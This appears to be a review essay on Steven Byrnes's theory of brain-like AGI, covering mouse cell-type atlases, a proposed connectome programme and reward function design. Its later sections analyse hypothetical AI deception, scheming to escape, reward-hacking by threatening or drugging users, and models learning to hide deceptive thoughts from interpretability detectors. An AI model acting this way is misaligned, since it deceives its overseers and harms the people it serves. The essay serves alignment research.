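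A related view is that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. Engineers often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another. On this view, a newborn's cortex is like the network after the first stage, with a lot still to learn but already able to do useful things.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador's position is less clear, although people often count him as an opponent too. He argued in 2019 that animals do too much too soon after birth for learning to explain it, so the genome must supply much of their behaviour through rules for wiring the brain. Byrnes could accept nearly all of this, but he objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. A foal that walks within hours of birth must have innate circuits somewhere, but its walking doesn't show that they are in the cortex.

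### Evidence from newborns

A newborn's behaviour would count against Byrnes's theory only if it were real, unlearned, and produced by the cortex or another region that supposedly learns.

Few examples clearly pass even the first test. Two well-known books on child development report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, which would be impressive if true. Other researchers think newborns stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music, and the argument has gone on for decades. On the second test, Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds of experience.

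Specialists give him some support on the third test. John Morton and Mark Johnson concluded in 1991 that regions below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023. They argued that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. They also argued that researchers have often credited the cortex with what the brainstem does.

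Byrnes hasn't reviewed this literature systematically and says he doesn't know which newborn experiments to trust. I think this is the best place for an outside reviewer to start.

 A developmental specialist could settle more with one convincing case of unlearned behaviour driven by the cortex than with any amount of general argument.

Some abilities that look innate may also be learned with only a little innate help. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that starts with one simple cue, a detector for when one thing sets another moving. The mover is usually a hand, so the model can use this cue to learn to recognise hands. If it can also find faces, it can learn where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing. The model shows that infants could learn about hands and gaze this way, but it doesn't establish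 that they do.

### Evidence from the layout of the cortex

The cortex handles vision, language, movement and planning with tissue that looks broadly similar throughout. Byrnes believes all of it runs more or less the same algorithm, with different settings and inputs. He points out that there is a gradual transition from the simpler three-layer cortex to the six-layer kind, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. If he is right, learning from scratch offers an obvious explanation of how one algorithm can do so many jobs, because a learning algorithm will acquire different skills from different data.

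This argument is weaker than the newborn evidence, because similar tissue could contain different innate connections, just as two identical memory chips can leave the factory with different programs. Byrnes addresses this with another argument, which is that some brain circuits seem to scatter incoming signals across many cells, perhaps at random. If the scattering is random, the genome can't specify which cell will carry which signal, so any circuit that reads those cells has to learn what their signals mean.

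### Counting cell types

Two atlases of the mouse brain published in December 2023 provide the most data relevant to the theory. They classify cells by which genes are active.

In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in 4,388,420 cell nuclei from 92 locations in 55 mice. Their software kept dividing the nuclei into smaller groups until it could no longer find at least three genes that distinguished two groups. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. To locate the clusters, they measured gene activity across 101 thin slices from one female mouse, then counted how many cell types were needed to account for 95% of the mapped positions in each region. The midbrain needed the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem.

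*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) groups about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain again had the most clusters, even though the team sampled far more cells from the cortex and related regions.

This is roughly what one would expect if Byrnes were right. A learning algorithm can grow by repeating the same parts, but each innate reaction needs its own circuit, and the genome can use distinct cell types to specify those circuits.

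Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, turn this idea into a claim about growth. Both worked on the Langlieb atlas. They propose that the number of cell types in a region follows a power law:

types = c × neurons^a

The exponent a is below one in the Learning Subsystem and above one in the Steering Subsystem. With made-up exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a learning region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region would have about 16 times as many. Byrnes compares the first case to enlarging a neural network without changing its code, and the second to business logic. To control swallowing, for example, the brainstem must coordinate dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping track of breathing, so food doesn't enter the airway.

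The two atlases make it likely that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits, as Byrnes's theory holds. They provide much less evidence for the theory's other half, that the cortex starts out without useful content, because evolution could have stored such content in the connections between cells of the same type. Their data are therefore also compatible with Pinker's view.

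Some of Yao's results also make the contrast less clear. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many clusters, but these resemble one another more than clusters in the cortex or cerebellum do. A single area of cortex also contains more clusters than many of the small cell groups in the hypothalamus, so the contrast depends partly on whether the comparison is between whole regions or small parts of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the cell types that serve survival are ancient and have changed little, while those in regions such as the cortex diversified faster. Chen and Macosko instead think natural selection keeps favouring new cell types in the Steering Subsystem. An atlas of one species isn't enough to decide between these histories.

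Yao's team warns that some of the clusters may not be real cell types, and Langlieb and colleagues say that researchers need more data to tell which clusters are fixed during development and which change with an adult's experience. Yao's team may also have undercounted types in the midbrain and hindbrain, where large neurons often broke during preparation.

The 2026 preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* is not the outside check that Byrnes wants. It hasn't been peer reviewed, and the two scientists thank Byrnes in the acknowledgments for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping during the writing. It does show that two experts on brain cells find his theory useful for explaining their own data. The data are more independent of him, especially Yao's.

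There is less evidence from primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled 18 brain regions in ten young adult monkeys, but included only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, the parts that matter most here. For humans, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* combines 433,369 nuclei from eleven donors. It provides a list of human cell types to investigate, but a map of the hypothalamus alone can't show whether its cell types are more diverse than those of the cortex.

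### Circuits that researchers have found in animals

Cell counts can't reveal what any particular cell does. For that, researchers need to record from cells or switch them on and off.

Asterisk cites two such findings in the hypothalamus. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in mice that help control loneliness, an unpleasant state that follows isolation and makes the animals seek company and interact more when they find it. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of neurons that combines the animal's current drive with social contact to control mating. These studies support Byrnes's claim that the Steering Subsystem contains social drives as well as hunger and thirst. But a mouse can detect company through touch and smell, so neither finding explains how a hardwired circuit could respond to a learned idea such as a colleague's disappointment.

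Stimulation experiments add to the list of drives. According to Chen and Macosko, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and something like social isolation in rodents by activating specific groups of cells. People have reported despair and shame when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus, but an electrode can also excite fibres that only pass through the area. Some patients felt déjà vu, which does not seem like an innate drive and may reflect effects on memory circuits elsewhere.

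Songbirds provide evidence about how learning affects reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it, and this feedback largely stops when the bird sings to a mate. The reward signal therefore depends on both something the bird has learned and its social situation. Byrnes's theory requires brains to be capable of this, and the finding shows that songbird brains are. It doesn't establish that the bird uses a Thought Assessor, since a different kind of circuit could also compare a note with a memory.

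Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. This closely resembles Byrnes's idea of many predictors that learn in parallel from different signals. It is evidence that evolution can build such an arrangement, though Byrnes extrapolates from 20 kinds of neuron in a fly to hundreds or thousands of predictors in a person.

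Researchers could trace the fly's compartments in detail because they have a complete wiring diagram of its brain. No such diagram existed for any mammal when Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, and Andrew Payne proposed to make five.

### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Marblestone and Payne set out their plan in a 2025 piece for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. They argue that AI developers have little to guide them in designing reward functions, while the working examples that evolved in brains remain unmapped. By 2025, researchers had mapped pieces of cortex about one cubic millimetre in size, while a whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. The mapped pieces also left out the deep regions that matter most for reward.

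The older method images very thin slices with an electron microscope, and people then spend hundreds of working years correcting the software's mistakes. The new one would work roughly as follows:

1. Technicians cut the brain into thick slabs and label its neurons with combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes.
2. They make the tissue swell, so that a light microscope can pick out details that would otherwise be too small.
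3. Robotic microscopes image the slabs in three dimensions.
4. Software traces each neuron and finds its synapses, and the barcodes help it tell a neuron from its neighbours.
5. Researchers check samples of the result with an electron microscope.

Marblestone and Payne say the programme covers "five species", but they list five brains from four species, because two of the brains are from mice.

| Brain | Reason for choosing it | When the map is due |
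|---|---|---|
| Male laboratory mouse | Not stated | End of year two |
| Female laboratory mouse | Not stated | No year given |
| Prairie vole | Forms monogamous bonds | Year four |
| Tree shrew | Closer to primates and highly territorial | Year four |
| Naked mole-rat | Lives in unusually cooperative colonies | Year four |

There is a good case for mapping both male and female mice. Yao and colleagues found 26 cell clusters that came mostly or entirely from one sex, and most were in regions that include the hypothalamus and hindbrain. Without maps of both sexes, what looks like a species difference between a male mouse and a vole might be a sex difference.

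In the first year, the organisation would install its microscopes, test its methods and release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres. After finishing its work on the male mouse in year two, it would spend year three labelling reward circuits and building an online viewer. In year four, it would add three species and invite AI safety researchers to a public event to search the maps for steering circuits. In the last year, it would finish the data, open the facility to outside users at cost and plan further work with government agencies.

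The first-year pilot would cover about 2% of a mouse brain, so the team would have to scale up fiftyfold in the following year.

### What it would cost and who would do it

Of the $150 million, about $50 million would pay for equipment and $100 million for staff, supplies, computing and data storage. Congress would need to add $30 million a year to the National Science Foundation's budget for five years.

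Marblestone and Payne say a mouse connectome once looked likely to cost a billion dollars and could "in the near future" cost closer to $30 million. The budget depends on this forecast, since it allots $150 million for five brains, or $30 million each. They expect later brains to cost less because the equipment will already be in place. But a tree shrew's brain weighs roughly six times as much as a mouse's, so it would need far more imaging and storage. If costs were twice the forecast, the same money would still pay for two or three brains, but the comparison between species would be weaker.

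They want the work done by a focused research organization, a non-profit start-up that hires a full-time team for a fixed period to build one thing, then closes or hands it over. A university laboratory would struggle to keep dozens of engineers on a single goal for five years, because its junior scientists need their own publications and its grants run out. A company would struggle to make money from a map that anyone could use for free. These reasons are sensible, but the proposers are not neutral. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up such organizations, and Payne leads one of them, E11 Bio, which is developing the cheaper mapping method. An independent cost estimate would be worth having before Congress committed the full amount.

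### From a wiring diagram to a reward function

Marblestone and Payne hope the finished maps will provide a template for building prosocial circuits into AI. This is the proposal's most doubtful step, because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect but leaves much of what they compute unknown.

Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit is a good test case. In its simplest version, reward is the product of arousal, friendship and the other person's apparent pleasure. Suppose a map showed a group of cells for each of these quantities, with all three groups connecting to a fourth that controls reward. The fourth group might multiply its inputs or add them. For an important enemy in distress, with arousal at 0.8, friendship at −0.5 and apparent pleasure at −1, multiplying gives a reward of +0.4 and adding gives −0.7. The same map is therefore compatible with an animal that enjoys its enemy's distress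 and one that is upset by it.

The diagram wouldn't show what the groups represent, either. Byrnes predicts that the groups for "friend" and "enemy" inhibit each other, but many other pairs of cell groups do too. Some signals, such as neuropeptides, can also bypass the wiring by spreading through the brain and affecting any cell that has the right receptor. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, and they are still working out how its circuits produce its behaviour.

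A more unified map of the brain would show experimenters where to look. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that testing Byrnes's ideas without one would be "something of a fishing expedition". With one, researchers could find the few cell groups that receive the right inputs and influence reward, and then record from them while an animal met a friend or a rival. Langlieb and colleagues also found small sets of genes, typically three, that distinguish 93% of the cell types they identified, which could help researchers target one type at a time.

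A map could also prove Byrnes wrong, which has so far been hard to do using his explanations of everyday life. His circuit needs signals from the brainstem's face and voice detectors to meet signals from the Thought Assessors somewhere that affects reward. If careful mapping found no such route in any social mammal, he would have to abandon the circuit or change it substantially. This test would make the maps valuable to his project even if they never led directly to code.

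The comparison between species is harder to defend as it stands. With one vole and one mole-rat, researchers can't tell which features belong to the species and which to the individual. Species also differ in diet, habitat and much else besides their social lives, so a researcher who found a thousand differences between a vole and a mouse wouldn't know which of them mattered for pair bonding. More brains would help, and they might be affordable once the equipment exists. Experiments on living animals could further narrow the list of differences that might matter.

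The plan is also in some tension with the cell-type evidence. The public event in year four would look for "motifs", or recurring patterns of wiring. But Chen and Macosko describe the Steering Subsystem as a collection of one-off circuits, and conclude that researchers can't rely on shared principles there and will have to study its cell types exhaustively. If they are right, recurring patterns will help least in the brain regions most relevant to AI safety. A full map would still be useful, but interpreting it would take much longer than one event.

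A smaller project might answer many of these questions. The first-year pilot could map the hypothalamus and the nearby regions that feed into it instead of another piece of cortex. It would miss long connections from the rest of the brain, including many from the Thought Assessors, so it couldn't test Byrnes's whole circuit. But it would show, at a fraction of the cost, whether the method works in the relevant tissue and whether researchers can infer function from wiring there. It would also reveal less about how the cortex learns, which is the knowledge most likely to help people build AGI.

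## Designing reward functions

Even with a complete map of the hypothalamus, someone would still have to write a reward function for a machine. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short pitch from December 2025, Byrnes argues that hardly anyone studies how to do this. He wants a research field that would try to find a reward function that makes an AGI care about people's welfare for its own sake, or to show that none exists.

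Byrnes begins his case for studying reward functions with how much depends on a few lines of code. If a programmer swaps the signs on AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing at Reversi, AlphaZero eventually becomes superhuman at losing, in effect a different game. Yet Byrnes thinks a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

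The right reward function is obvious for a board game but not for honesty. The code can only deduct points for a lie that something has detected, so "negative reward for lying" is in practice "negative reward for getting caught lying," which sounds like a bad idea.

### Existing work on rewards

Research on designing reward functions already exists. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research agenda in which an agent learns its reward function from a user's feedback. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sorted the causes of misalignment in reward-trained agents and suggested remedies for each. These causes include badly specified rewards and wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Byrnes's complaint makes more sense as one about variety, since he thinks people have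 too narrow an idea of what a reward function could look like.

He counts three older ideas as a start. One is a curiosity drive, which rewards an agent for meeting things it didn't expect. A simple version is:

reward = points from the task + b × prediction error

Here b sets the strength of the curiosity drive. In a large maze with one prize, an agent without this drive might never find anything to guide its search. With it, the agent gets a small reward for exploring each unfamiliar corridor.

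Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, such as waypoints for the boat in Coast Runners. But if the person fetching a sweater earned a point for each stair climbed, they could collect points all day by running up and down. Deducting a point for each stair descended prevents this, because every round trip then adds up to zero. Bonuses that cancel out like this only help the agent find what the main reward already favours, so they can't make up for a main reward that lacks a good goal.

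In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches somebody act and infers what reward function would explain their choices. This is appealing because nobody has to write the goal down. Byrnes doubts it would help much with a brain-like AGI, because its world-model would have no labels. Programmers would first have to find which of its entries, if any, stood for the human or for what the human wants. He also isn't convinced that wanting whatever one person wants right now would make an AGI safe.

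### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes published a glossary, *Reward Function Design*, alongside the pitch. Its most important distinction is between "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world, and "non-behaviorist" ones, which also depend on what is going on inside the agent. Byrnes says that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. Curiosity is an exception because it rewards surprise, which depends on what the agent believed.

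An example with made-up numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a lie is worth 5 points to an AI because it makes a task go more smoothly, and the developers deduct 20 points when they catch one. If they catch a fraction p of the lies, the average reward for lying is:

5 − 20p

If an AI gains 5 points for each lie and loses 20 whenever the developers catch one, the effect of training depends on how often they catch it. If they catch half of its lies, the average reward per lie is −5, and the AI learns to avoid lying. But some lies are harder to spot. If the developers catch only one in ten of a certain kind, the average is +3, so training strengthens the habit of telling that kind. Doubling the penalty to 40 points still leaves an average of +1.

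Now suppose the reward function can read the AI's thoughts and deducts 10 points whenever the AI thinks "I am deceiving my supervisor". The average reward for lying is then 5 − 10 = −5, even for a lie that nobody would discover. If the detector recognises only a fraction q of these thoughts, the average is 5 − 10q, which becomes positive again once q falls below one half. The developers no longer need to catch every lie, but the detector must keep working as the AI learns.

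In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on behaviour will eventually produce an AI that pretends to be cooperative while it looks for a chance to escape. The AI would start by breaking small rules without getting caught and learn that doing so is generally good. A few undetected lies could instead teach it only a narrow habit, such as fudging one kind of report, but Byrnes expects the broad lesson because breaking rules unseen would keep earning rewards in many different situations.

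People sometimes behave well when no one could catch them. In Byrnes's thought experiment, a supernatural being offers to get his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens are too far away for him ever to see, and nobody will know. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens would feel bad, and on his theory that feeling is a punishment from his reward function. An AI whose reward depended only on its behaviour would get no such punishment.

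An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view, but not one that has gone behind the sofa. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, a person could shut their eyes and soon feel better. Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor lets the belief that a spider is nearby trigger the punishment too, which he calls "generalization upstream of the reward signals". For compassion, he proposes that the predictor updates only when another person is physically present, so it can respond to people who are far away without gradually learning to ignore them.

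The glossary also distinguishes two ways that training can go wrong. Outer misalignment, or specification gaming, is when the reward function rewards something the programmer didn't want, as with the boat that spun in circles. Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, is when the learned value function misjudges a new plan. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because their value function rates taking it as bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. That is good for the person, but if an AI avoided a reward in the same way, a programmer relying on that reward to steer it would lose control of it. Early, incomplete training can therefore cause problems too, and how long reward should keep reshaping an agent's goals is a separate design question.

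### Why ordinary rewards might produce a ruthless agent

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, gives Byrnes's fullest argument that the obvious reward functions will fail. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument goes roughly like this:

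1. An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science keeps finding actions that it would almost never hit on by chance. Something has to explain how it finds them.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Otherwise, it may imitate skilled people.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will require consequentialism.
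4. Algorithms that search for whatever maximises an objective are ruthless unless their programmers do something to prevent it.
5. Nobody yet knows what the programmers should do.

The opening step is hard to dispute, though readers asked how Byrnes could know that imitation and the pursuit of a goal are the only two explanations. One suggested that people also learn from chance observations that surprise them, but that explains how people acquire knowledge, not how they choose what to do with it. A better objection is that an AI could combine the two, first imitating people and then learning to pursue outcomes as a decent person would.

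To defend the third step, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of subjective years. Humans in a similar position invented science and industry. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would have to depend on results, and that the influence of human text would fade as new learning accumulated. A reader replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that a model could judge new lessons by the values it already had. The reader thought it more than 50% likely that such models would stay nice, but neither the reader nor Byrnes had an experiment that could settle the question.

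The answer doesn't affect brain-like AGI, which by definition chooses actions through reward learning and planning. For this kind of system, the argument depends on its last two steps.

Byrnes returned to these in July 2026 in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*. One of his examples is a program that a graduate student evolved to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. The researcher Victoria Krakovna has collected many similar cases. They are good evidence that a search for high scores will find loopholes, but they don't show how often this happens, because a list of failures leaves out successful training runs. The five-in-a-row program also had no representation of people, so it could not have been kind or cruel to them.

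Some critics object that reinforcement learning doesn't literally produce agents that maximise reward. Byrnes accepts this, but says an agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. He is right that a mixture of goals is safe only if it includes concern for people. But his argument then relies less on examples of agents chasing points and more on the claim that concern for people won't appear by accident.

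How much agents come to care about reward itself may depend on their training. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which an agent can either reason about how to get reward or learn behaviours that happen to earn it. In the model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer it starts, the more variety it needs. This is only a hypothesis from a simple model, but AGI training would probably be very varied.

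The FAQ also deals with several proposed remedies:

- **Fix bad behaviour when it appears.** Byrnes says that blocking an exploit leaves the agent's motives as they were. Researchers have had ruthless agents to study for decades and still don't know how to make them kind. But most of those agents lived in worlds that contained nobody to be kind to, so they were poor subjects for the study.
- **Rely on laws and markets.** An AGI might cooperate because cooperation pays. Byrnes expects this to last only until AGIs are numerous and capable enough to take what they want. Someone who expects humans to keep the upper hand for longer will find this remedy more attractive.
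- **Use a trained model as the judge.** When researchers searched for images that would get the highest score from an image classifier, they got bizarre pictures. Byrnes thinks a person paid for years to impress a language-model judge would similarly find a way to fool it. Developers could penalise the AGI for straying into unfamiliar territory, but that would also penalise the original ideas they want from it.
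- **Let competition favour kind AGIs.** Evolution found kind reward functions by trying huge numbers of them over many lifetimes. By Byrnes's reading of one estimate, it used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times.

Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to keep this kind of AGI from being fatal, because on his theory people also choose their actions by reward learning and planning, and most people aren't ruthless. "Ruthless by default" is his prediction about the reward functions developers will write if nobody finds that solution in time.

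### The proposals of Silver and Sutton, LeCun and Hawkins

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to build such agents. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. It suggests that a neural network could produce the reward by combining measurements that suit the user's request. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to match.

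In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes responded that an AI that maximised this reward could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, and could drug them to make them sleep. If a wearable tracker counted the steps, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also threaten the user into reporting satisfaction.

A reader thought that user feedback would teach an AI to dislike threats before it became dangerous, because a young AI would be too weak to threaten anyone successfully and its clumsy attempts would get bad ratings. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on which lesson the AI learns. An AI that learned "threats are bad" would get the same ratings during training as one that learned "threats that fail are bad", but the two would behave very differently later.

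Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton should have spotted the flaws, and takes their failure to do so as a sign that they "are not actually trying". That seems harsh, since they presented the idea as a sketch and said other approaches might be possible. Byrnes also acknowledges that Silver has said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed an agent with a built-in "intrinsic cost" that measures how bad its situation is. The agent would plan its actions to keep this cost low. Byrnes says the objectives LeCun suggests would have horrifying results if an agent pursued them ruthlessly. Hardwiring the cost would stop the agent's learning from changing it, but a programmer would still have to decide what to hardwire.

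Hawkins, who sees no risk of catastrophic AGI accidents, gives a similar role to the "old brain". Byrnes calls all three analyses cursory but credits the researchers for having proposals, since most people in the field have none.

The disagreement has practical consequences. In the FAQ, Byrnes lists groups trying to build AGI this way, including Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab, LeCun's AMI Labs and Byrnes's own employer, Astera.

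### How much depends on the reward function

Byrnes compares teaching a person to drive with teaching an AI. A person needs a little instruction and about a week of practice, while by his estimate an AI takes dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. He argues from this that researchers will eventually go back to building agents that learn the way people do.

Readers pointed out that a learner driver has a head start, having spent years moving around in the world and watching other people drive. Engineers have also spent more than a century redesigning cars, signs and roads to suit human abilities, after accidents that killed tens of millions of people. One reader concluded that prior experience and a helpful environment explain much more of the gap than a better reward function does.

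This weakens the comparison but not the case for reward design, because how fast an agent learns is separate from the goals it develops. AlphaZero would presumably learn just as efficiently with the signs of its reward swapped. The objection matters more to someone who hopes that studying human drives will make AI learn faster.

A reader of the glossary recommended some published proposals for goals that would let people shut an AI down. Byrnes replied that these proposals were about an AGI's motivations, which people usually describe in words or in mathematics that leaves out the hard parts, whereas a reward function has to be code that runs. He also asked why anyone who could write the perfect motivation as code would still need a reward function, since they could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the planner.

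Reward design is worth studying only because nobody has a perfect specification of human values, which would make reward unnecessary. The aim is to find reward function code that is simpler than human values but leads a learner towards something like them, as evolution seems to have done. Because this code doesn't spell out the resulting values, reading it won't show what goals the trained agent will have, which makes a candidate hard to check.

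One reader proposed getting around the problem by making an AI cautious, whatever it wants. If x is the amount it has of the thing it values, its satisfaction would be:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

The number a sets how cautious the AI is. Its satisfaction rises quickly at first and never goes above 1. Suppose a is 1 and the AI is certain to get 2 units if it cooperates, which gives a satisfaction of about 0.86. If a successful rebellion would win it the whole universe and a failed one would leave it with nothing, rebelling would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 86%. A modest guaranteed amount could therefore keep the AI cooperative.

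A superintelligence might well have a better chance than that. The reader suggested paying it from an automated account, so that the reward for cooperating would be almost certain too. But developers would still need a training method that reliably made the AI this cautious. The reader thinks training with payments would achieve this, and says experiments should test that before anyone uses the scheme.

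### Training on an agent's thoughts

Thought-dependent rewards face an objection that many safety researchers consider decisive. If developers punish an AI whenever a detector finds a bad thought, they may teach it to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, made this point in 2022. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those same tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. In the lying example, training would push q down until deception had the higher expected reward again.

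Byrnes agrees with them about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, from February 2026, he argues that a brain-like system could avoid the most direct version of the problem because it would store beliefs and desires separately. His simplified model treats desire as a weighted sum over beliefs:

value of a plan = d₁b₁ + d₂b₂ + …

Each b describes something the agent believes about the plan, such as "this would deceive my supervisor", and each d is how much the agent likes or dislikes that feature. Rewards change the d's, while the b's change when the agent's predictions turn out wrong. A punishment for deception therefore makes the agent dislike deception, but doesn't directly push it to represent deception differently. In a language model, the same training adjusts everything, so hiding the thought may be the easiest way to avoid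 the penalty.

A week later, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent already knows two ways to deceive, and only one sets off the detector. Punishment won't create the undetected one, but if the agent happens to try it and it works, reward will make it more frequent. The agent could also reach it gradually, through plans that set off the detector a little less each time. He still considers this much less hopeless than the equivalent for language models.

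One reader asked whether the brain's detector might just be very robust. Byrnes doesn't think so. He believes that many autistic adults find the innate reaction to another person's anger so unpleasant that they unconsciously learn to avoid triggering it, while still understanding that the person is angry. An agent's knowledge could therefore remain accurate but lose its connection to the reward. People who avoid thinking about a suffering friend do something similar.

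Another reader suggested creating a similar separation in a language model by letting interpretability signals change only the parameters that hold its desires. Nobody knows whether such parameters exist in today's models, or whether developers could create them without making the models less capable.

The post *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger of such training grows with how easily a model can disguise the relevant thoughts without damaging its own thinking, and with how strongly training favours having those thoughts. *Intentional Design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents steering a model during training as an improvement on the usual cycle of training, testing and trying again.

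*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on using model internals in training, while acknowledging the fear that this would break the tools used for auditing. Developers could use one deception detector in training and keep a second only for checks. This would help if the two relied on different signs of deception, but an agent that had learned to evade one would probably evade both if they relied on the same signs.

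## Giving an AGI human-like social drives

A detector that reads an AGI's thoughts helps only if the developers know which thoughts to reward. Developers taking the social-instinct route would base that choice on human drives. Between March and July 2026, Byrnes published three posts about putting such drives into a machine. The longest, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, collects ideas that he describes as mostly new to him and in great need of scrutiny.

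### What to keep and what to leave out

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the drives behind compassion and pride, and drop the versions of these drives that apply to enemies, which lead to spite. The simplest way is to lock the friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend. He doesn't worry that such an AGI would be too soft on bullies, because sympathy for their victims would be enough reason to stop them.

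But on his theory, people recognise a feeling in someone else partly by having felt it themselves, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. Developers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AGI to recognise it.

Sympathy alone would be disastrous, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure could strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. In people, Approval Reward counters this by making them proud of following norms and respecting what others want. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two together harder still.

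In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related proposal to give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother and her baby are a rare case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one influence it. Byrnes doesn't discuss this proposal in his notes, but he does discuss the general idea that AGIs must love humanity. He thinks love works on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and approval, so he sees little need to study it separately. A maternal AGI would also need code that identified humans as its children, and it might overrule them, as mothers often do.

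### What the human example proves

Byrnes argues that if people can do things that eventually lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI presumably can too, and that if they can't, things will go badly whatever anyone builds.

The proposal depends heavily on what "sufficiently human-like" means. Since an AGI would fall outside the human range, its developers couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They would need an explanation of how each drive combines with experience to produce moral feelings, and Byrnes says no textbook provides one yet.

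A reader of his March post suggested that some people may do good only because their intelligence is limited. With a mind like John von Neumann's, the reader might have gone into mathematics or computer hardware, where good work is easy to recognise, and neglected philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers could limit an AGI's intelligence to keep it safe, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit.

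Byrnes agrees that the argument needs heavy caveats, and notes that humans are building misaligned AGI right now. He still thinks a weaker version works, since at least some people are making the situation better, and AGIs don't have to have the same mix of characters as the human population. But even the best people live among others who can correct them, so their example is weaker evidence about a single AGI with nobody to answer to.

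Sociopaths complicate the picture further. If intelligent people can lack these drives, developers who got them slightly wrong could build a very capable sociopath.

For these reasons, it makes more sense to treat people as case studies than as a blueprint. Byrnes compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

### Pride and the imagined supervisor

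One of his case studies is pride. In the March post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he uses it to rescue alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of building AIs that do only what their supervisors would approve of.

An agent built to maximise its supervisor's ratings has a reason to deceive or brainwash the supervisor. In 2018 the researcher Abram Demski compared this with a simpler problem, in which an agent built to maximise the output of a scoring program might edit the program to always give top marks. Designers can avoid this by having the agent judge every plan with the current program, which gives "edit the program" a low score. Similarly, if the current supervisor could judge each plan, they would give "brainwash the supervisor" a low score.

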